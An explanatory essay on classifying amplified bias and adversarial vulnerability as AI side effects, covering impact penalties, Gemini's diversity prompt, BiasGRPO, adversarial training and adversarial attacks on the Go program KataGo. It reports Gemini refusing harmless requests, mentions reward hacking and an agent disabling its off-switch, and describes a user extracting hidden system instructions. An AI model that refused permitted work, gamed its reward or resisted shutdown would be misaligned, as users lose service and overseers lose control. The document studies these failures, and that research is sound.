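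The bias column has a different problem. Most of its entries describe a pattern across many decisions, whereas the survey's typical side effect follows from a single action, such as driving through a puddle. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this by considering side effects that depend on an agent's whole sequence of actions. Pedestrians might tolerate an occasional splash from a self-driving car but object if it happens all the time. In one version of the paper's example, a mild side effect occurs only if the car drives fast through puddles during more than 25% of its trip.

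A hiring scorer's recommendations over a year could form a sequence of this kind, with the gap between men and women as the side effect. Srivastava and colleagues limit how often each kind of side effect may occur and how much performance the agent may give up to stay within that limit. To repair bias, Zhao and colleagues similarly limited the ratio of men to women across a whole set of pictures. But Srivastava and colleagues' agent learns from examples already sorted by side effect, typically by a person, so someone must recognise the pattern first.

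### The case for the label

Amplified bias and adversarial vulnerability are both undesired, and the experiments with photographs showed that both can accompany success at the intended task. In each case, the objective rewards success at the task but may leave out the fault, as the box-moving robot's objective leaves out the rug.

The term "side effect" can also include errors of recognition. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar cite a self-driving car's failure to detect a construction worker's hand gestures as an example of a safety-critical side effect. If that counts, it would be odd to exclude biased or fragile predictions merely because they are predictions.

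According to the survey, side effects that don't stop an agent from finishing its task are typically hard to identify at design time. The same is true of amplified bias and adversarial vulnerability, since a held-out test can miss them. Someone who already thinks in terms of side effects would at least know to look beyond the main score.

Amodei and colleagues offer another reason to accept the label. They regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding *negative externalities*, which are harms to people outside a decision. Bias often causes such harms. For example, a firm that buys a scorer benefits from its speed, while the applicants whom the scorer underrates are harmed.

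### Bias inside the intended output

Under the survey's definition, a side effect occurs *in addition to* the intended effect. When a robot dirties a rug while moving a box across a room, the dirty rug is separate from the movement of the box. When a system produces a biased ranking of applicants, the bias is within the ranking itself, which is the output the firm wanted, and removing the bias means producing a different ranking.

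If we counted any unfairness as a side effect because the intended effect was a *fair* ranking, we would have to count every error as a side effect. We could say that a thermometer that reads two degrees too high has the intended effect of measuring temperature and the side effect of adding two degrees, but we would learn nothing about the thermometer by describing it this way.

Whether bias counts as a side effect depends on whether the objective is incorrect or incomplete. The care-management algorithm's scores were the main effect of pursuing an incorrect objective, and calling them a side effect would suggest that the objective was sound. The label fits better when the objective is incomplete. For example, a model that recognises activities well but also uses gender as a shortcut is doing the intended task, and the bias is an unwanted addition.

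Feedback loops fit the term "side effect" even better. Police software that changes which incidents officers record has an effect on the world that its objective leaves out, so it also meets the narrower definition of a side effect as an unmodeled effect on the environment. Even so, Amodei and colleagues classify feedback loops under *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In their example, a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can turn into permanent dominance.

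### Vulnerability before an attack

The 2021 survey excludes "negative side effects that result from intentional adversarial attack", but ends by proposing to treat increased vulnerability to attacks as a side effect. These statements would be consistent if the survey excludes only the damage that attackers do, and not the weakness that lets them do it.

The wording of the exclusion also helps with this decision. The article leaves out the results of an attack but still calls them side effects, so the exclusion limits the article's scope without changing the definition.

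Separating vulnerability from attack removes the contradiction but creates another problem. Under either of the survey team's definitions, a side effect is an effect of an agent's *actions*. A classifier that has not yet labelled a picture has taken no action, but it may already be fragile, because fragility is a property of the system. When an opponent exploits that weakness, an effect does occur, but it results from a deliberate attack and so falls under the exclusion.

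The first of two ways to resolve this is to look at failures that involve no attacker. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists "natural adversarial examples" among unintended failures. These are inputs that nobody has altered but that a system still gets wrong. The paper also lists common corruptions such as fog, noise and tilted images. A car that misreads a stop sign in fog and drives on has caused an undesired effect without an attacker. This approach covers only part of the problem, because some weaknesses appear only under carefully chosen changes. The classifier with 1,000 small weights, for instance, was stable under random noise.

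The other option is to treat *training* as the action. The developers train a model to be accurate, and the model also becomes fragile. Vulnerability is then a side effect of training, as drowsiness is a side effect of a medicine. Demir and colleagues used the phrase similarly when they called growing bias a side effect of reinforcement learning. This reading makes sense of the 2021 remark for both faults, but the actor is now the developer or the training algorithm, and the thing affected is the model. Methods designed to stop robots from breaking vases therefore do not necessarily apply.

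### Rival ways to classify the faults

The most obvious alternative term is *misspecification*, which covers both incorrect and incomplete objectives. Amodei and colleagues classify both side effects and reward hacking as forms of it. The care-management algorithm is a clear case of misspecification, whether or not we call its bias a side effect.

The class is not wide enough for everything, though. We can see this by applying their test of perfect learning to some of the findings about bias and attacks:

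- A classifier that minimises errors will always guess the majority when it has no other clues. Perfect learning would not change this, so the objective is at fault.
- Gradient descent can put too much weight on weak features. More data or a different solver reduces the resulting bias, so the fault lies in learning.
- In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier is fragile however much data developers collect. The objective is again at fault.
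- In the bottleneck task of Stevinson and colleagues, a wider network removed the vulnerability without any change in the loss. Amodei and colleagues would attribute this to an insufficiently expressive model.

Each fault thus appears on both sides of the line, and a developer has to find the cause before choosing this label.

Amodei and colleagues named fairness and security among related problems, separate from accidents but often overlapping with them, and did not list bias or attacks as side effects. They made one exception, for systems that learn from a reward model. A neural network that calculates the reward can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and the system in training may find them, which puts it in the role of the attacker. They classed this problem as reward hacking.

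Siva Kumar and colleagues divide failures by intent, listing eleven intentional failures, each caused by an adversary, and six unintended ones. Side effects and reward hacking are separate entries among the unintended failures, but bias has no entry of its own in either group. They define a side effect as a reinforcement learning system disrupting its environment while trying to reach its goal, so the definition would not cover a photo tagger.

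Their division doesn't clearly separate a vulnerability from an attack. In seven of the eleven intentional failures, the attacker breaks no traditional rule about access and may send the system a query just as any user would. These failures are intentional because of the sender's purpose, so the same weakness can cause both intentional and unintended failures.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) uses recorded incidents to identify six mechanisms of harm. Three involve intent to harm: systems designed for harm, misuse, and attacks. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and *integration harm*, in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where people use it.

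In this scheme, biased output counts as an AI failure, along with errors and malfunctions. Hoffmann reserves the phrase "unintended side effect" for integration harm. In one example, Starbucks scheduled its staff with a program that matched shifts to the expected number of customers. This saved money but gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes. The program's objective left out something that mattered to the workers, just as the robot's objective left out the rug.

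| Scheme | Amplified bias | Vulnerability and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Related problem of fairness | Related problem of security; reward hacking if the weakness is in a learned reward |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | No separate entry | Attacks are intentional failures; natural adversarial examples are unintended ones |
| Hoffmann | AI failure | Attacks on AI systems |
| The 2021 remark | Serious side effect | Serious side effect |

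No other scheme in the table groups the two faults together as side effects. The 2021 proposal could still be right, since each scheme serves a different purpose and Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once. The care-management algorithm could be classed as an AI failure because its output was biased, or as an integration harm because an accurate predictor of cost was used to choose patients by need.

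Hoffmann also tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents from a public database and linked 89 of them to AI failures. That count includes errors and malfunctions as well as bias, and the database relies on press reports, so we can't use it to estimate how common biased systems are.

### Side effects without a value alignment problem

A system has a *value alignment problem* if its objective conflicts with what people value. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar think that misaligned systems are more likely to have side effects, but that a side effect alone does not show that a system is misaligned.

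One example is self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars had instructions not to run into obstacles, which is what their users wanted, but they lacked the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds into leaving. The developers later solved the problem by adding this knowledge. The other exception is a side effect that the system cannot avoid. If every road to a destination has puddles, a passenger may accept some splashing to get there.

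This makes it harder to infer a fault's cause from how we classify it. Even if we agree that a biased prediction is a side effect, the objective could still be sound, and the system might need better information, as the pulse oximeters probably did. Finding a side effect is therefore not in itself a reason to rewrite the objective.

The exception for unavoidable effects is harder to apply to bias. In the survey, the user is the one who learns about the side effect and accepts it. The user of a hiring scorer is the firm, which may accept a disparity that rejected applicants would not. For the label to be useful here, someone has to ask the people affected, as well as the firm, whether they accept the disparity.

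### What depends on the label

The label a team gives a fault can determine who deals with it. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process based on their taxonomy. Before deploying machine learning, engineers there must prepare a *threat model*, an analysis of who might attack a system and how. Security staff also have a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. A weakness that a team classifies as a side effect might not go through this process.

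Hoffmann likewise matches remedies to the mechanisms of harm. Security practices can reduce attacks and misuse but not integration harm, for which Hoffmann recommends assessing the likely effects on people before deployment. Testing and performance standards can reduce AI failures. In the 2021 survey, severity also matters because it affects whether designers should redesign a system.

Calling these outcomes side effects also suggests using tools developed for side effects, such as *impact penalties*, which reduce an agent's reward when it disturbs its environment. With these penalties, designers don't have to list in advance everything the agent should leave alone, so they would be very attractive if they also worked for bias and adversarial attacks.

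### Relative reachability

An impact penalty needs a baseline, meaning a state of the world for comparison, and a measure of how far the agent has moved away from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure d asks how many possible states of the world the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) If s is the current state, s′ the baseline and N the number of possible states, then

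d = (1/N) × the sum over all states y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room, and a vase can be intact or broken. That makes four states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two with a broken vase, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If the fast route through the vase gives a reward of 10, the slow route gives 9 and β is 4, the fast route is worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 after the penalty, so the robot takes the slow route.

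The penalty can still permit necessary damage. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. If making the omelette earns a reward of 50 and breaking the eggs also incurs a penalty of 2, the robot should make the omelette.

Whether an outcome counts as a side effect depends on the baseline it is compared with. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, their simulated agent took sushi off a restaurant conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. When they instead used the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt put it back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, a baseline called *stepwise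 inaction*, avoided both problems.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. They concede that the exact measure is impractical in more complex environments, because it compares all pairs of states and needs a simulator to work out the baseline.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure disturbance by what an agent could still achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

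penalty = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

The agent's reward for the step is then its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. The scale can be the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ controls how cautious the agent is.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one that rewards an intact vase and one that rewards standing on the right of the room. The robot can attain 10 points under the vase goal and 8 under the position goal if it does nothing, but 0 and 9 if it breaks the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is the total change, 10 + 1 = 11, and the scale is the total for doing nothing, 10 + 8 = 18. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 11/18 = 0.41 points. It would lose 0.02 points for a step around the vase that changed only the position goal, from 8 to 8.5.

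The formula deliberately penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than it could if people switched it off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues tested a version of their method that plans several steps ahead, and it achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. An ordinary agent failed three. Relative reachability failed two, but it used an older baseline, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their design choices. In one gridworld, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. They explain that the ability to achieve one goal often goes together with the ability to achieve others. For example, a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases.

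### Why the penalties miss a skewed prediction

Relative reachability can also be applied to a photo tagger instead of a robot. A picture can have no gender label, the label "man" or the label "woman", and it stays unlabeled if the tagger does nothing. If people can edit or erase labels, all three states remain reachable after the tagger acts, so the penalty is zero. If labels are permanent, applying either one makes the other two states unreachable, for a penalty of 2/3. The penalty is the same for either label, whether it is correct or wrong.

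The total penalty is equally uninformative. Suppose 67 of 100 pictures of cooks show women. A tagger that labels 67 of the pictures "woman" receives the same total penalty, 66.7, as one that labels 84 of them "woman". A larger β would only push both taggers toward leaving pictures unlabelled.

Attainable utility preservation with random auxiliary goals does no better. Depending on which goals are drawn, it might penalize "woman" more than "man" or the reverse, but the difference would have nothing to do with who is in the picture.

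A penalty has more to detect when biased decisions affect people's lives, but a stepwise inaction baseline can miss the harm. Leaving a sick patient out of a care programme has the same immediate result as doing nothing, so this baseline treats it as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar weakness. If a car on a winding road would crash whenever the driving agent did nothing, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside the car, because the crash would spill it too.

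The reasoning behind impact penalties also applies poorly to bias. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. A room with an unbroken vase probably reflects those preferences, but the unequal spending in the hospital's records does not, and a penalty on change would favour leaving that spending pattern unchanged.

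### Why they miss a latent weakness

Two self-driving cars might have vision systems that classify every ordinary road sign the same way, even though one system is robust and the other mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if someone adds a few stickers. As long as nobody adds stickers, the cars take the same actions and incur the same penalties. Training with an impact penalty therefore gives the robust system no advantage.

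The penalty may also fail during an attack. To calculate it, the car must predict what its next action will change. If it misclassifies the sign as a speed limit, it has no reason to predict a collision at the junction. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar point out that methods of this kind assume the agent represents its surroundings well enough to calculate the change, and an adversarial input violates that assumption.

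One proposal by Amodei and colleagues comes closer to the idea of a latent weakness. They suggest penalizing the potential for harm, so that a cleaning robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never meant to use the water there. But the measure they discuss, *empowerment*, concerns how much control an agent has over its environment. For vulnerability, we would need to measure how much control an opponent has over the agent, which robust accuracy already does roughly.

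*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation to allow any scoring function in place of future reward, and adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A developer could presumably supply a score for unequal treatment or robustness, and the penalty might then respond to it. But the developer would first have to know that the objective omitted equal treatment or robustness, whereas Turner and colleagues designed their penalty for cases in which nobody has specified what counts as a side effect.

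## What repairs have achieved and what they have broken

Impact penalties don't respond to skewed predictions or hidden weaknesses, so developers have tried repairs that target those faults directly. Changing the label removed most of the measured bias from the care-management algorithm, but Demir and colleagues' corrections to a chatbot's training only slowed the growth of bias. Other repairs change a model's instructions, reward, training examples or network. A repair can pass its developers' tests and still fail on inputs they didn't consider, so the most useful evidence comes from retesting systems after repair.

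### Instructions added around a model

The easiest repair is to change the model's input without changing the model. Image generators often exaggerate stereotypes. The Guardian's *‘We definitely messed up’* (2024) cites an investigation in which Stable Diffusion, asked for a "person at social services", overwhelmingly drew people with darker skin, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States are white. A developer can counteract this by adding words to the user's request before the generator receives it, so that "a doctor" becomes, for instance, "a female South Asian doctor".

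Google added the ability to generate pictures of people to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and withdrew it about three weeks later. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) describes pictures that users had posted, including Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. The tool also often refused to draw white people.

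Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

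Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. Gemini uses a language model to expand each request into a detailed prompt for the image generator. The Guardian reported that one user had got Gemini to reveal what looked like its hidden instructions for this step. Apparently, the language model was to add terms for gender and ethnicity whenever the user had left them out, so that all groups would appear equally often. Gemini may have invented this text, but it resembles an instruction that someone uncovered in OpenAI's Dall-E.

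If the text is genuine, it suggests a simple explanation. Someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity because the date and the uniform imply it. The rule treats the missing ethnicity as a gap to fill. The repair is then incomplete in the same way as many training objectives, since it requires variety but not historical accuracy. The Guardian considers the instruction only part of the explanation, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing.

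Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such instructions reduced accuracy. They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, but couldn't include Gemini because Google had disabled its ability to generate images of people. Each of their 756 test cases names a group of people in a historical event and records which races or genders took part. The models generated images of each group, and a classifier then estimated the race and gender of every face.

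One score is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Another, which we can call excess diversity, is

(number of racial groups shown − number truly involved) ÷ 7

A picture that shows three groups at an event that involved only one scores (3 − 1)/7, or 29%. These are the averages for DALL-E 3:

| Prompt | Categories correct | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
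| No added instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Instruction to show diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Same instruction, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |

The instruction lowered accuracy by about eight points. DALL-E 3 showed too many groups even without it, perhaps because OpenAI's own hidden instruction was already in effect.

The last row adds a second repair to the first. A language model processes retrieved Wikipedia facts about who took part and adds them to the image generator's prompt. This made the pictures more accurate than they were with no diversity instruction, without retraining the generator. The test somewhat favours this method because Wan and colleagues also used Wikipedia to establish the correct answers, using GPT-4o to label them. Two people checked a sample and judged about 93% of those answers correct.

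The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, is less reliable than its figures for race. It matches the average relative increase across four comparisons for DALL-E 3. The two gender comparisons dominate that average because they start from a base of only 5.2%. The scores in one of the two gender rows are also identical to Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places on all four measures, which may be a copying error.

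Google's second repair took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported the update on 28 August. By then Google had replaced the image model, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* also mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail. It gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell which change fixed the historical pictures or how completely. If the fault lay in the added instructions, a new image model alone would not have fixed it.

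### A new reward for an existing model

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) redesigned the training objective. They took Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Microsoft had not trained on human preferences, and trained it further towards a reward that measures only how biased a text is. They kept the network and everything it had already learned.

The reward model's training data consisted of 2,930 sentences from three existing tests of stereotyping, arranged in 9,000 sets of four. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. A statistical method converted these choices into a score from 0 to 1 for every sentence, and a small network learned to predict the scores. A neutral sentence about a chess player's strategy scored 0.96, and a sentence calling Arab people violent scored 0.

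Training used GRPO, the method from the experiment by Demir and colleagues, with four answers per prompt. Reddy and colleagues argue that GRPO suits bias reduction because nobody can define a perfectly unbiased answer. If a prompt is so loaded that all four answers are biased and score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the last answer is still well above the average of 0.2, so training makes answers like it more common.

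They compared the result with two older methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of good and bad answers. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains the model on answers it generates itself, but relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward.

| Test | Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | BiasGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of text about social groups (BOLD) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
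| Toxicity of continuations (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Correct answers to ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Correct answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

Toxicity on BOLD roughly halved. The gain on BBQ was statistically significant but small. The correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is always that the text doesn't say, but the trained model still chose a person more than two-thirds of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing randomly among the three choices. With eight answers per prompt instead of four, the BBQ score rose to 37.8%.

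The improvement on BBQ didn't carry over to a second model. On Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, BiasGRPO again reduced toxicity, but accuracy on BBQ fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. DPO and PPO also lowered accuracy, though by less. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions of this kind for Llama to learn from.

They acknowledge a risk of circularity, because language models made every judgement behind the reward and may have passed on their own biases. As a precaution, they rotated between three models. They also checked the results by repeating the training with an older reward model based on human judgements. With that model, toxicity on BOLD fell only to 0.022, but the BBQ score reached 31.0%, almost the same as before. They conclude that their method works as well as human annotation and avoids circularity.

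The second part of that conclusion goes too far. The check shows that GRPO can reduce measured bias without machine-made judgements, but the new reward may still have biases that the three language models share, since the tests might miss them too. BBQ supplied both one of the tests and sentences for the reward model, so that test isn't fully independent of the repair.

A reward for unbiased text gives no credit for relevance, so an answer that changes the subject can score as well as a tactful one. Some of the trained model's answers suggest this problem. When a prompt claimed that there was a jihadist in the White House, the model replied that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army. When a prompt asked it to fill a blank with "he" or "she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues defend both answers as avoiding a harmful premise, and they take the steady TruthfulQA score as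 evidence that the model still understood its prompts. But a multiple-choice test might not detect such changes of subject, just as BBQ missed the growing bias in the free-text answers that Demir and colleagues studied.

None of the tests used prompts written to defeat the repaired model, so we don't know whether the improvement would hold under a deliberate attack.

### Training against the attack

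Researchers have tested repairs for adversarial vulnerability much more aggressively. The best known is adversarial training, which took its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Madry and colleagues (2018). It minimises the worst-case loss with two nested optimisations. The inner one keeps the classifier fixed and searches for the allowed change to each training example that most increases the loss. The outer one keeps those changes fixed and adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss on the altered examples. Training alternates between the two because each adjustment creates new weak points.

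For the earlier classifier with 1,000 small weights, the inner step lowers every input value, which moves the total for a "yes" input from 0.5 to −0.5. With the common loss ln(1 + e^(−total)), this raises the penalty from 0.47 to 0.97, and the outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce this higher penalty. Shrinking weights that contribute little evidence can now lower the penalty, a benefit it did not have in ordinary training.

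Neural networks have no such shortcut. Developers approximate the inner step by changing the input a little at a time in the direction that raises the loss, and pulling the total change back whenever it leaves Δ, the set of allowed changes. With seven of these small changes, each update to the network takes about eight times the usual computing.

Many developers mix the two losses. Elimadi, for example, trained small networks on

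α × L(x) + (1 − α) × L(x_adv)

where L(x) is the loss on ordinary inputs, L(x_adv) the loss on altered ones and α is 0.5. This formula helps to decide whether adversarial training is a patch or a change of objective, because we can rewrite it as

L(x) + (1 − α) × [L(x_adv) − L(x)]

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty on the extra damage an attacker can do. Setting α to 0 gives the pure worst-case loss, so that loss is also the ordinary loss plus a penalty. Adversarial training is a patch because it leaves the labels, the original examples and the architecture unchanged, but it fills a gap in the objective. The 2021 remark pairs incomplete objectives with redesign of the entire model, but here developers can complete the objective, at least for the changes in Δ, without such a redesign.

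A repair can reduce ordinary accuracy only modestly, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, where it fell by 4.5 percentage points. The effect of a repair is harder to determine when an attacker can respond to it.

### Opponents that adapt in Go

The board game Go is a good test of this. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The best programs are far stronger than any person. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that the game should favour the defender, because an opponent can only make legal moves and playing well in general does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks.

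In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so its training rewards it for beating an opponent that plays as it does. They trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

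The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The researchers then patched KataGo with a fixed rule that keeps it from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, and KataGo played about as well as before.

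But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7% of games, even though KataGo was looking ahead far enough to play at a superhuman level.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so their wins come from a specific flaw in KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

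In December 2022, KataGo's developers began mild adversarial training, starting 0.08% of practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary was winning 0 of 50 games. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, it won 47% of games, still by capturing rings of stones.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on these positions, which by then had gone on for more than twice as long. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new defender. The third replaced KataGo's *convolutional network*, which builds up information about the board from small neighbouring areas, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained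 this program from scratch, and it won two of three games against professional players.

The table shows the adversary's win rate before and after it could adapt to each repair. *Visits* measure how much a program looks ahead before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 visits to be superhuman.

| Repair | Wins for an attack known before testing | Wins for a new or retrained attack |
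|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Same, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Same, to May 2024 | Not reported | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

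The middle column shows what a developer would see after testing a repair against the attack that prompted it. By that test, every repair with a reported result worked.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of adversarial training, a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the original cyclic adversary had won over 95%. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make attacks on KataGo require an impractical amount of computing. However, training the adversaries for the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, which is a practical obstacle to using this method.

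The rule against early passing is the only repair in the table that completely closed off the weakness it targeted, and that was possible because the researchers could describe the weakness exactly. The cyclic weakness is harder to describe in a rule. Successive adversaries built rings of different sizes, with different arrangements of stones inside. A person who understands one version can easily deal with the others, but the networks learned to defend only against the versions they had practised.

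Practice on cyclic positions also didn't protect KataGo from unrelated attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules prevented it from taking the compensation it expected. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

The vision transformer is the most informative test of the claim about redesign. Its builders replaced the architecture and trained every parameter anew, which is about as close to an "entire model redesign" as a repair can get. It still had the old weakness, and even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won a few games. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from convolutional networks, because they evaluate groups of stones by a local method that fails on large groups. This experiment is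 strong evidence against that explanation.

The redesign kept training by self-play. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the vulnerability, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. If they are right, the fault lies in the stated objective, which measures success against one kind of opponent, and a new network trained on the same objective will have the same fault. That would support the 2021 claim about cause and show that a redesign has to change the objective.

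They leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer might do better, or that the weakness might come from deep learning in general. They also cite concurrent work in which a network combining both architectures was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it, but did not test either idea.

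### Repairs that exchange one fault for the other

The Go experiments tested only vulnerability, and Reddy and colleagues studied only bias. When the same classifier has both faults, a repair for one can make the other worse. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, argued that adversarial training can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that fairness constraints can make a classifier easier to attack.

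Both effects depend on how far examples lie from the *decision boundary*, the line where a classifier's output changes. An attacker who can move an input by ε can change the output for any example within ε of the boundary. A repair that moves the boundary away from some examples moves it closer to others.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A classifier uses one measurement to separate equal numbers of cars and cats. The cars are all rather alike, with an average measurement of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The cats vary more, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier answers "cat" if the measurement is above a threshold t, and an attacker can shift any measurement by 1. The error rates for cars and cats are then

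ordinary: 1 − Φ(t + 2) and Φ((t − 2)/2)

under attack: 1 − Φ(t + 1) and Φ((t − 1)/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three sensible goals lead to three different thresholds:

| Goal | Threshold | Ordinary errors (cars, cats) | Errors under attack (cars, cats) | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary errors | −0.34 | 4.8%, 12.1% | 25.5%, 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.24 | 1.3%, 18.9% | 10.8%, 35.2% | 23.0% |
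| Equal ordinary errors | −0.67 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 36.9%, 20.2% | 28.6% |

The second row corresponds to adversarial training. Cars are packed closely together, so many lie just within the attacker's reach, and moving the threshold away from them protects many at once. Cats are spread out, so the same move exposes fewer of them. The average error under attack falls by about two points, and a developer who reported only that average would call the repair a success. But the gap between cats and cars grows from 7 to 18 points in ordinary errors, and from almost nothing to 24 points under attack.

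The third row corresponds to a fairness constraint that both classes have the same ordinary error rate. Meeting it moves the threshold from 1.66 to 1.33 from the average car, and the share of cars that an attacker can newly turn into errors rises from 21% to 28%. The cats become safer, but not by enough to offset this, so the average error under attack rises by about three points.

Fairness rules usually compare groups of people rather than two classes of object, but the geometry is similar if one group's cases tend to lie closer to the boundary. A neural network is more flexible than a single threshold because its boundary can bend around a group. Finding the size of the trade-off in a real system therefore requires measurements for each group, with and without an attack.

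Defining fairness differently doesn't remove the conflict in this example, because no threshold gives cars and cats equal error rates both ordinarily and under attack. A threshold of −0.33 makes their error rates under attack equal, at about 25%, but leaves their ordinary error rates at 4.8% and 12.2%.

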